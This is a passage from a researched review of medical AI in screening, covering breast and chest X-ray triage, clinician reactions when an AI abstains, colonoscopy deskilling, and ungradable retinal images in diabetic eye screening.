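Radiologists had caught 141 of the 223 cancers in the last column and missed the other 82. With the software, those 141 would be missed too, almost doubling the number of missed cancers from 148 to 289. In return, 5,803 women without cancer would be spared a recall. The 0.20 threshold comes from a standard formula that gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, but few patients would weigh a missed cancer and a needless recall that way.

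Bernstein and colleagues then allow for radiologists reading better once most of the normal images are gone. In their main scenario, radiologists find 30% of the cancers in the remaining images that they used to miss. At the lower threshold, that is about 39 cancers, enough to offset the 30 lost, so they estimate that a 36% smaller caseload would cause no additional missed cancers. They say that the 30% is hypothetical and that nobody knows the true rate. Radiologists would need to find 23% of the cancers they used to miss to break even at this threshold. If they found 10%, there would be about 17 more missed cancers than before. At the higher threshold, even finding all 66 missed cancers would not make up for losing 141.

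Software designed to detect existing cancers may reduce radiologists' reading more while missing a smaller share of cancers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms in which radiologists would read only the examinations the AI rated as high-risk. This would reduce human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In the American simulation, the lower threshold missed 4.2% of the cancers found at screening and reduced reading by much less. Both studies used past images, so they can't show how radiologists would behave.

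The prospective Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD compared ways of reading the same women's mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, compared with two radiologists, AI alone detected 2% fewer cancers and AI with one radiologist detected 4% more. Both passed the study's non-inferiority test. This is evidence that the software can work as a first reader, though radiologists still made the decision on examinations it flagged.

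Hovda and colleagues interpret the European guidelines on double reading and the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight, as currently allowing AI to replace at most one of the two radiologists. They add that regulators still have to define oversight, and that the definition might eventually permit AI-only reading of low-risk mammograms.

### Normal chest X-rays

Companies have come closer to removing people from chest X-ray reading. Many chest X-rays are normal, and software that reported them by itself would shorten the queue for other patients. Oxipit's product was the first to receive a European CE mark for autonomously reporting chest X-rays with no abnormality, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*.

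Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, pooled 11 studies of such software. It flagged 97.8% of abnormal X-rays on average and correctly cleared 94.8% of normal ones, but the confidence interval for the second figure ran from 53.0% to 99.7%. Individual studies show the trade-off better:

- In a Danish hospital study, the software missed 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays but cleared only 120 of 429 normal ones. Radiologists would still have had to read more than nine-tenths of the images.
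- In a Dutch hospital study, it cleared 867 of 1,445 normal X-rays but missed 18 of 225 abnormal ones, or 8%.
- In an Indian study of about a million X-rays, it cleared 99.8% of the images and missed a third of the abnormal ones.

The most impressive result in the review comes from a real-world Russian study of 575,549 preventive check-ups, also led by Vasilev, in which the software reportedly had a sensitivity of 99.9% and no false alarms. That would require 45% of the people screened to have had abnormal X-rays, but the review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. The calculation seems to count every X-ray that the software passed to a doctor as abnormal. A more reliable figure is that 290 of the roughly 315,000 X-rays the software cleared were abnormal, or about one in 1,100.

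Vasilev and colleagues' conclusion that these systems are ready for clinical practice seems premature for hospitals, where the software did worse than in check-ups of healthy people. Only two of the 11 studies they reviewed were prospective, and they rated five as having a high risk of bias.

In the UK, autonomous reporting faces legal and clinical obstacles as well as the question of accuracy. The country has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report, but autonomous reporting was still illegal as of April 2026. The regulations on medical radiation, known as IR(ME)R, require a human operator to sign the final report, which must cover what the image means for the patient. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal, and software that analyses only the image can't take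 that history and those symptoms into account.

Nash and colleagues favour autonomous reporting if the law changes and strong safeguards are in place. They list the definition of "normal" as one unresolved problem, because studies disagree about whether it includes harmless changes from ageing or past surgery. Nobody has settled who would be liable for an error. Patients are also wary of autonomous AI. In a Royal College of Radiologists survey, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

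Errors would also be harder to notice. When a radiologist and an AI read the same image, a disagreement alerts someone to a possible error. If the AI reads alone, nobody notices a missed tumour until the patient becomes ill. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the software has cleared. The samples would need to be large, because at an error rate of one in 1,100, a radiologist checking 1,000 cleared X-rays would expect to find about one error.

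### Where the saved work goes

The number of readings doesn't fully measure workload, because AI can create work elsewhere. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replayed the screening of 45,602 women at two London centres, with Google's AI in place of the second reader. When a case needed arbitration, pairs of readers examined it as they would in the clinic.

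Human screen readings fell by 50%, or by 46% when the researchers counted women whose images the AI could not process, such as those with implants. But arbitrations rose by 142% at the first centre, from 891 to 2,158, and by 22% at the second, from 2,558 to 3,125. The first centre arbitrates only when the two readers disagree, and the AI disagreed with the human reader much more often than a second person had. The second centre arbitrates every proposed recall, so it already had more arbitrations and the AI added fewer.

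The researchers assumed that an arbitration takes as long as five screen readings and estimated net time savings of 36% and 44%. These estimates appear to leave the original arbitrations out of the starting workload. Including them lowers the saving to about 33% at the first centre and 34% at the second. The work also shifts from quick readings to difficult discussions, and different staff may handle each.

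The arbitrators also discarded most of the AI's advantage. Before arbitration, the arm with the AI had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared as interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two people. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. Arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or developed it before or at the next screening. As with the school bus in Austin, people made the wrong decision after the software had correctly prompted them to check.

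The arbitrators had some reason to overrule the AI. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers could check, it had marked the wrong place. Arbitrators also had to reject many false alarms, which raised specificity in the AI arm from 88.2% to 96.8%. The final result was about as accurate as two human readers. Arbitrators might dismiss fewer early cancers if the software gave clearer reasons for flagging an image.

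MASAI had no such surge, with consensus meetings for 3.8% of women in the AI group and 3.7% in the control group. This is probably because a radiologist in MASAI could dismiss the software's marks, whereas in the London design every disagreement with the AI went to arbitration.

England is now testing AI on a much larger scale in the EDITH trial, which launched in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, says the trial will test software in place of the second reader, so arbitration of disagreements between the software and the first reader will be worth watching. The Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for UK radiologists, welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick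 fix'* but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

Norwegian figures support that warning. Hovda and colleagues estimated that reading screening mammograms took 6.5 person-years of radiologists' time in 2024. Replacing one of the two readers would save about 3.3 person-years, but reading takes up only 9% of the work at Norway's breast centres, so the total workload would fall by 4.5%. The actual saving may be smaller, because the estimate allows a minute per reading, while the median recorded time was 25 seconds.

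More recalls could also cancel the saving. Following up a recalled woman takes a radiologist about an hour, about as long as 60 readings. On the Norwegian figures, the saving would disappear if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to about 4.9%. Recalls did not rise significantly in the Swedish trial, but a programme that sets its AI to be more sensitive could end up with more work than before.

### Reading a richer mix of cases

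Triage and rule-out also change how often radiologists see cancer. Without AI, a reader in the Swedish trial saw about one cancer in every 200 examinations. The rate was one in 14 on the list of examinations scoring 10, and about one in 1,000 on the single-reading list. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which is called the *prevalence effect*. When it is common, they report it more readily, so they miss less but raise more false alarms.

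Part of this change is rational. By Bayes' rule,

**odds of cancer after seeing a sign = odds before × how much more common the sign is in women with cancer**

Suppose a shadow is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. In an ordinary batch, with five cancers per 1,000 women, a woman with this shadow has about a 9% chance of cancer. On the Swedish high-risk list the chance would be about 61%, and on the single-reading list about 2%. A radiologist who knows which list an image came from should therefore treat the same shadow differently depending on the list.

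The calculation assumes that the shadow and the AI's score are independent evidence, but the software may have given the image a high score because of that shadow. A radiologist who then counts the shadow and the score separately will be too suspicious. When the score is low, a radiologist who sees a shadow may dismiss it too easily.

The Swedish researchers used the prevalence effect deliberately. They showed radiologists the scores, hoping to reduce false alarms on low-risk images and missed cancers on high-risk ones. Detection rose by 29% and the false-positive rate barely changed, at 1.5% against 1.4%, which is consistent with that hope. But the marks could have produced the same pattern, so the trial did not measure the prevalence effect itself. Knowing that software has singled out an image may also influence a doctor, whatever the mix of cases. Researchers have tested a related question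 with clinicians who learn that an AI has declined to answer.

There is even less evidence on speed. Lång and colleagues counted readings but did not time them. They calculated that their procedure would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work per 40,000 women, assuming 50 readings an hour for every type of image. Triage probably removes the quicker readings, and the suspicious images that remain take longer, so the time saved is likely to be less than the 44% reduction in readings.

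A day of difficult images may also be more tiring. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who no longer see normal X-rays will become less confident about calling one normal, and that trainees will never learn to. Bainbridge made a similar point about operators losing skills they don't use, although here radiologists would lose practice with easy cases. Nash and colleagues suggest more frequent breaks and mixing some normal X-rays back into radiologists' lists. If those X-rays came from images the software had already cleared, reading them would keep radiologists in practice and help check whether the software had missed disease.

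## Clinicians who are told that the AI has declined to answer

Researchers often estimate the benefit of deferral from records of what doctors decided without AI. They run the AI on the same cases, use its answers where it seems likely to be right, and use the doctors' old answers for the rest. This assumes that doctors will decide the declined cases as they would have without AI. But a doctor may know that the AI examined the case first and gave no answer, and may treat that as a clue. In one experiment, 259 American clinicians more often failed to give a needed treatment when the AI declined to advise them.

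### Gains calculated from past readings

CoDoC, a system from Google researchers, decides whether to accept a diagnostic AI's answer or defer to a clinician. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) trained it on the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true result (for example, from a biopsy) for each past case. CoDoC uses these to find the range of scores in which clinicians are right more often than the AI, typically in the middle. It defers to the clinician when a score falls in that range and otherwise accepts the AI's answer. It needs no access to the images or the AI's inner workings, so a hospital could add it to a commercial product.

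The researchers used past British mammograms to compare the usual two readers checking every woman with CoDoC deferring to those readers on some cases. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives without missing more cancers, and readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, it cut false positives by 5–15% with three of five commercial AI products but brought no improvement with the two most accurate. Even with the unfair advantage of being trained on the test cases, CoDoC barely beat those two products working alone. Their confidence scores were almost no help in picking out cases that a radiologist would read better.

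The mammogram result relies on readings from 2012 to 2015, when radiologists routinely read every woman's images. With CoDoC, they would do about a third as many readings, mostly of images for which the AI's prediction was uncertain. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledged assuming independent readings and called for prospective studies. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes the research as "purely theoretical". The 25% is therefore an estimate of what CoDoC could achieve if radiologists read deferred images just as they did before.

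### An experiment with 259 clinicians

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure in hospital. The usual causes are pneumonia, treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, treated with steroids. A patient can have more than one of these conditions, or none. A clinician therefore makes three decisions per patient, and an AI can advise on some and abstain on others.

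The researchers prepared 45 cases from real patients' records, each with a medical history, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the true diagnoses. Each clinician worked through nine cases online, the first three without AI. In the other six, a program scored each of the three conditions from 0 (unlikely) to 100 (likely). The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. Before continuing, this group had to confirm that they understood the message to mean that the AI might or might not have predicted the condition, and that they should judge for themselves.

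The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which of the AI's 135 scores, three for each patient, to withhold. They withheld 28, on which the AI was right only about 10% of the time, and showed the other 107, on which it was right 91% of the time. No hospital could do this, because it would need to know the diagnosis already. But this method let the researchers measure how clinicians respond to abstention separately from how well an AI recognises its hard cases.

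On the 28 affected decisions, the results were as follows. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from working without AI.

| | No AI | Mostly wrong AI advice | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
| Unneeded treatments, among patients who did not need them | 40% | 55%* | 41% |

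Bad advice led clinicians to give more unneeded treatments and to miss more needed ones. Abstention prevented the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the extra missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in acute respiratory failure. They compared each result only with the no-AI figure, so the improvement from 50% to 55% could be due to chance.

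The rise in missed treatments is also less certain than it appears in the table. Before collecting data, the researchers registered diagnostic accuracy, meaning whether clinicians identified each condition correctly, as their main outcome. Accuracy was 63% without AI, 53% when the AI gave wrong advice and 62% when it abstained, so abstaining avoided nearly all the harm from wrong advice. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% with abstention, but this increase was not statistically significant. Missed treatments and missed diagnoses both rose, so clinicians probably did become more likely to overlook a condition when the AI abstained, but the size of the effect is unclear.

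The other 107 decisions matter too, because a hospital would use the whole system. On these, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI and 83% in the group that saw some deferrals. Weighted by number of decisions, overall accuracy was roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with abstention. A simulation based on the usual assumption, that clinicians are as accurate on withheld decisions as they are without AI, would have predicted 79%. In this experiment, that assumption overstated the overall benefit only slightly, but it would have hidden the shift towards missed treatments.

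### Why clinicians may have missed more treatments

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the deferral to mean the AI had found no sign of the condition, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. This explanation fits the finding that clinicians missed about as many treatments after a deferral as after wrong advice. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the condition that had no score. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia may consider heart failure first.

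Clinicians rated the affected cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they worked without AI (1.17). They may have taken the abstention as a warning, but it did not make them more accurate.

The researchers also compared groups of clinicians. They did not test these differences for significance, because the groups were too small.

- **Training.** Among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, accuracy fell from 66% to 48% with wrong advice and was 61% with abstention. Among physicians, it fell from 62% to 52% and was only 54% with abstention. Missed treatments were about 10 percentage points higher with abstention than without AI in both groups.
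- **Experience with AI.** Clinicians who had used a decision-support tool in their practice were as accurate with abstention as without AI, at 61%, and their missed treatments rose by only 2 points. Among those who had not, missed treatments rose by 13 points.

Experience may teach people what a deferral means, which would make the problem fairly easy to fix with training. However, the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be men and physicians, so something other than experience could explain the difference.

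An online survey can't reproduce the pressure of treating a real patient. These clinicians spent about 20 minutes on nine written cases for a $50 gift card. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with the later ones. A real system would also mistakenly leave some wrong scores on the screen, and clinicians would probably follow some of them.

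### A wildlife task with a better result

Several of CoDoC's developers had already worked on an experiment in which telling people that the AI had deferred improved their answers. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. About 70% of these contain no animal, because wind or heat can trigger the camera. An AI separated the empty photographs from the others and deferred on about 1% of all the photographs.

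The researchers showed 198 people online 80 photographs that the AI had deferred and asked whether each contained an animal. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a message that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both. The AI's predictions were right for half of the photographs.

Telling people only that the AI had deferred significantly improved their accuracy, from 58.4% with no message to 61.9%. Showing them the prediction made them less accurate on average. When the prediction was wrong and they saw no deferral message, they were right only 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing. People and the AI tended to struggle with the same photographs, so a correct prediction often confirmed what people already thought, while a wrong one tended to come when they were unsure and easier to mislead. This supports withholding an unreliable answer instead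 of showing it with a warning.

Several differences could explain why the message helped here but not in the hospital cases. In the wildlife task, the AI withheld its only prediction, so no other predictions were on the screen to distract people. Participants could also take the message as a sign that a particular photograph was difficult, because they did not know that the AI had deferred on all 80. Bondi and colleagues think this made people concentrate harder, although they did not record how long anyone spent on the photographs. Looking again at a photograph may also reveal a distant animal, whereas rereading a patient's file may not settle whether the cause is pneumonia or heart failure.

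The experiments also used different baselines. Jabbour and colleagues measured unaided accuracy before introducing the AI. In the wildlife task, participants had already practised with the AI and saw photographs with and without messages mixed together. The 58.4% is therefore not a true no-AI baseline, and someone who saw no message may have assumed the photograph was easy. Bondi and colleagues doubted that their results would hold for other tasks or for people with more expertise.

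A hospital would need to test the wording of its own deferral message. "Pneumonia not assessed" might be harder to mistake for a negative result than "the model defers to you", but neither experiment compared wordings. Some systems avoid the problem by never abstaining. In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists saw a risk score for every examination.

### Whether routine AI use weakens unaided skill

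Participants in these experiments used the AI for less than an hour. Over months or years, doctors who are used to AI help may become worse at working without it. This would matter for any system that abstains, because its users would lose that help on the hardest cases.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

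Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such an AI in late 2021. After that, the examination date determined whether the AI was switched on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

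The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to prompts become less focused and motivated without them. If so, randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in their unassisted groups were also using AI on other days.

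The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so it can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed that winter. In one large change, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 after it. Doctors may have been more hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed, since the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of them.

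The examinations with AI also suggest that something else had changed. Their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% doctors achieved before they had any AI. An earlier trial had found that the same product raised detection by about a fifth, so the rate should have risen if patients and doctors had stayed the same. A shift towards patients with fewer adenomas would explain why both rates were low. So could a loss of skill, if the AI made up for only part of it. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% was not significant after adjustment, so chance may have contributed.

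Budzyń and colleagues note that detection fell most at the centres that had started with the highest rates. An unusually good three months tends to be followed by more ordinary ones, whatever technology doctors use. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per examination before and 0.063 after, but these were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate decline.

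Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave similar reasons for caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss. It described the Polish result as an early signal and said that changes over time, seasonal differences or changes in the mix of patients might explain it.

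### Later colonoscopy studies

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The trial measured skill by the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

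| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the improvement among less experienced doctors while they were using AI. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was gone were 0.93 times the original odds, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The interval excludes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but a smaller loss is still possible. The AI had not improved these doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it.

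The two studies may both be right, because they measured skill at different times. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. A temporary loss would still matter for a system that abstains, because its users constantly switch between working with and without help, as the Polish doctors did.

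The Norwegian results are weaker evidence about less experienced doctors. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the group had about a year and a half of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, discussed by Pedersen and colleagues, that also found no decline without AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of six doctors, reported that those who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies.

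In all these studies, doctors still examined every patient themselves. The studies can therefore show whether AI makes doctors less attentive, but not what happens when AI takes over the easy cases and doctors get less practice, which was Bainbridge's concern. To test that, researchers would need to randomly assign some doctors to work with an AI that clears normal cases, then compare how well they perform without AI with how well colleagues who had kept handling all cases do.

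## Eye screening when the camera image cannot be graded

When an AI declines to advise a hospital doctor, the doctor is already with the patient, but screening for diabetic eye disease often takes place in clinics with no eye doctor. The nearest eye doctor may be 100 kilometres away. If the software can't grade a photograph, the patient may have to travel that far to be examined, and some never go.

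### Why the software rejects a photograph

Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can lead to blindness but usually causes no symptoms at first, so health services regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. A grader checks the photographs for signs such as leaking vessels and refers patients who have them to a specialist. An autonomous grader is a program that does this without a clinician. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* lists three that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared: LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), EyeArt and Aeye-DS.

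Early signs of diabetic retinopathy are small, and blur or shadow can hide them. A poor photograph of a diseased eye may therefore look like one of a healthy eye, and a program that graded it could give a false all-clear. To prevent this, most programs check image quality first and return "ungradable" below a threshold chosen by the developer. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google and its partners set their threshold to favour accurate diagnosis, and that a clinic could in principle choose a different one.

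### Google's program in Thai clinics

Thailand had 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019). Half of the specialists worked in Bangkok, while most patients lived at least 100 kilometres from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually practise.

Nurses in local clinics took the photographs and sent them to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that most nurses felt able to recognise retinopathy but not to judge how severe it was. They emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and results typically came back one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking images by instant message and usually had an answer within days.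 MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the whole process could take up to 10 weeks.

Google's program could in principle give a result in less than 10 minutes. The researchers visited 11 clinics over eight months to observe and interview nurses who used it. The program rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in its first two hours.

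Clinic staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. This was worse for these patients than the service the AI had replaced, in which a specialist would have looked at the same photograph remotely while the patient waited at home. Nurses sometimes wasted time retaking or editing a photograph, and rejections frustrated them when they could see no disease in the image.

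Referring everyone whose image was rejected to a retinal specialist would also have overloaded the specialists. Thailand aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or about 2.7 million. If the program had rejected images from a fifth of them, each specialist would have had about 2,700 extra patients a year.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the researchers changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began reviewing ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records and referring only the patients who needed it. This restored human review for images the program couldn't grade.

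*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured the program's accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The program detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the specialists who also read every image as a safeguard detected 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. The screening programme referred 31.5% of patients, a figure that combines referrals for disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images. Because a specialist checked every image, the study can't show what happens to patients whose images are rejected in a clinic without that safeguard. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, listed better attendance after referral among the possible benefits the study left unresolved.

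### How often programs reject images now

*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) notes that IDx-DR could grade 96.1% of cases in the trial that led to its US authorisation. Cases that cannot be graded are usually much more common in routine use. The rates below come from Brant and colleagues' study of Google's program, now called ARDA; Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues' *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026); and Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues' *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (2026), a review of six studies.

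| Program and setting | Ungradable | Eye drops to widen pupils | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARDA, 45 sites in India | 20.9% | If every photograph failed | Brant and colleagues |
| IDx-DR, German diabetes hospital | 26.1% | No | Hunfeld and colleagues |
| EyeArt, US primary care | 29.4% | No | Leigh and colleagues |
| IDx-DR, US adults | 35.0% | No | Leigh and colleagues |
| ARDA, Thailand, 2025 study | 58.3% | For part of the study | Leigh and colleagues |
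| IDx-DR, US children and young people | 0% | No | Leigh and colleagues |

The German figure leaves out another 10.5% of patients, from whom staff could not get a full set of images. Only 63% of patients at the hospital received a grade. The hospital banned retakes once the software had rejected an image, so a clinic that allows them should be able to grade a larger share of its patients.

Like other systems that abstain, these programs decline to grade patients in some groups more often than others. In India, ARDA rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people. Pupils shrink and lenses cloud with age, and both changes make the retina harder to photograph. Only 32% of the German patients with pupils narrower than 3 millimetres received a grade. The software rejected the images of 61% of patients with a cataract obscuring the right retina, but there were only 18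 such patients.

The rejection rate also depends on who takes the images. One nurse at the German hospital failed to get images from 15.8% of her patients, and another from 3.3%. The software rejected 46.9% of a medical student's image sets on the first day of training, none by the fourth day, and 18.8% after a six-month break. Practice, better lighting or eye drops can therefore prevent some rejections. Hunfeld and colleagues avoided eye drops because the drops can trigger a dangerous rise in eye pressure, but they cite a study in which this happened to only two of 6,760 people.

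Diseased eyes may be harder to photograph. German staff could not get a full set of images from 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients. The researchers tested each factor separately, so age and pupil size may explain part of this difference. But a clinic would probably be wrong to assume that patients whose images cannot be graded are as healthy as the rest.

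Most people with type 2 diabetes whose first eye photographs cannot be graded turn out not to have retinopathy. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* (2012) followed 3,567 such people. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% again had ungradable images. As a fallback for patients with ungradable images, Scotland's programme offers an examination with a slit lamp, a microscope that lets a clinician look into the eye directly.

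Specialists can read some of the images that software rejects. In the Indian sample, ARDA rejected 947 images, while specialists found 596 ungradable, so they could grade at least 351 of ARDA's rejections, or 37%. In Germany the share was about a sixth. Remote review would spare patients whose images specialists can grade a trip, but the others would still need drops, another photograph or an in-person examination.

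### Programs that accept almost everything

A program can also fail by rejecting too few images. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, tested the screening program RetinaLyze in 10 Danish general practices. The program flagged no images as poor, but human experts judged 18.6% ungradable. It missed disease in 5 of 19 affected eyes overall and in 3 of the 15 with gradable images, so it missed two of the four with poor images. Four eyes are far too few to estimate a rate, but the program did not recognize these as hard cases, and in ordinary use it would have wrongly reported two of them as free of disease.

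*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports that a program used in India graded 682 of 686 eyes. Human graders found 50 of the eyes ungradable. The program flagged only four of those 50, and none of the 21 that had cataracts. A buyer who compares products by rejection rate alone therefore can't tell whether a low rate reflects good photographs or a poor quality check.

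### What happens after a referral

Many patients who are referred to a hospital after AI screening don't go. In *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Chauhan, Goyal and colleagues (2025) screened 390 people aged 60 or over in Punjab, India, and referred 159 to a district hospital because of disease or ungradable images. A month later, only 23 of them (14.5%) had been to a health facility. Patients and health workers blamed the cost, the journey and a lack of knowledge about the disease. The study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people were avoiding hospitals, so attendance may be higher in normal times.

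Attendance was better in the six studies that Leigh and colleagues reviewed. They pooled the results and estimated that referred patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03), although the results varied widely. Some programmes also phoned patients or sent them reminders, which may account for part of the gain.

A randomised trial in Rwanda tested whether telling patients about a referral sooner affected attendance. The AI decided whom to refer in both groups, but one group heard immediately and the other heard three to five days later, after human grading. Of those told immediately, 51.5% attended, compared with 39.6% of the others. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025) reports that they also attended sooner. The benefit may not extend to patients with ungradable images, whom the trial excluded,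 because hearing "we couldn't read your photograph" may feel less urgent than hearing "you have signs of eye disease".

Few studies report separately what happens to patients whose images cannot be graded. Three of the six studies in the review either excluded ungradable images or had none. The other three counted these patients as referrals, together with patients who had signs of disease. An earlier review, *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025), also concluded that the dropout rate was unknown because the studies lacked data on ungradable images.

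The Thai study with the 58.3% rejection rate is somewhat reassuring. It counted ungradable images as a reason for referral, and 89.1% of referred patients in the AI group attended. Leigh and colleagues give two attendance figures for the nurse-graded group, 70.9% and 77.3%, and the difference between the AI and nurse groups was not statistically significant with the second. Patients in the AI group also received automatic text reminders, so a clinic that sends none shouldn't expect the same attendance.

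### More people examined

AI screening has its clearest advantage when the alternative is telling everyone with diabetes to see an eye doctor. Wolf and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in a randomised trial in the United States, reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination because it took place during a diabetes appointment, while only 22% of those given an ordinary referral completed one. But the patients were young and none of their images was ungradable, so the trial provides little evidence about older people. Wolf and colleagues warn that images taken without drops are more often insufficient in adults.

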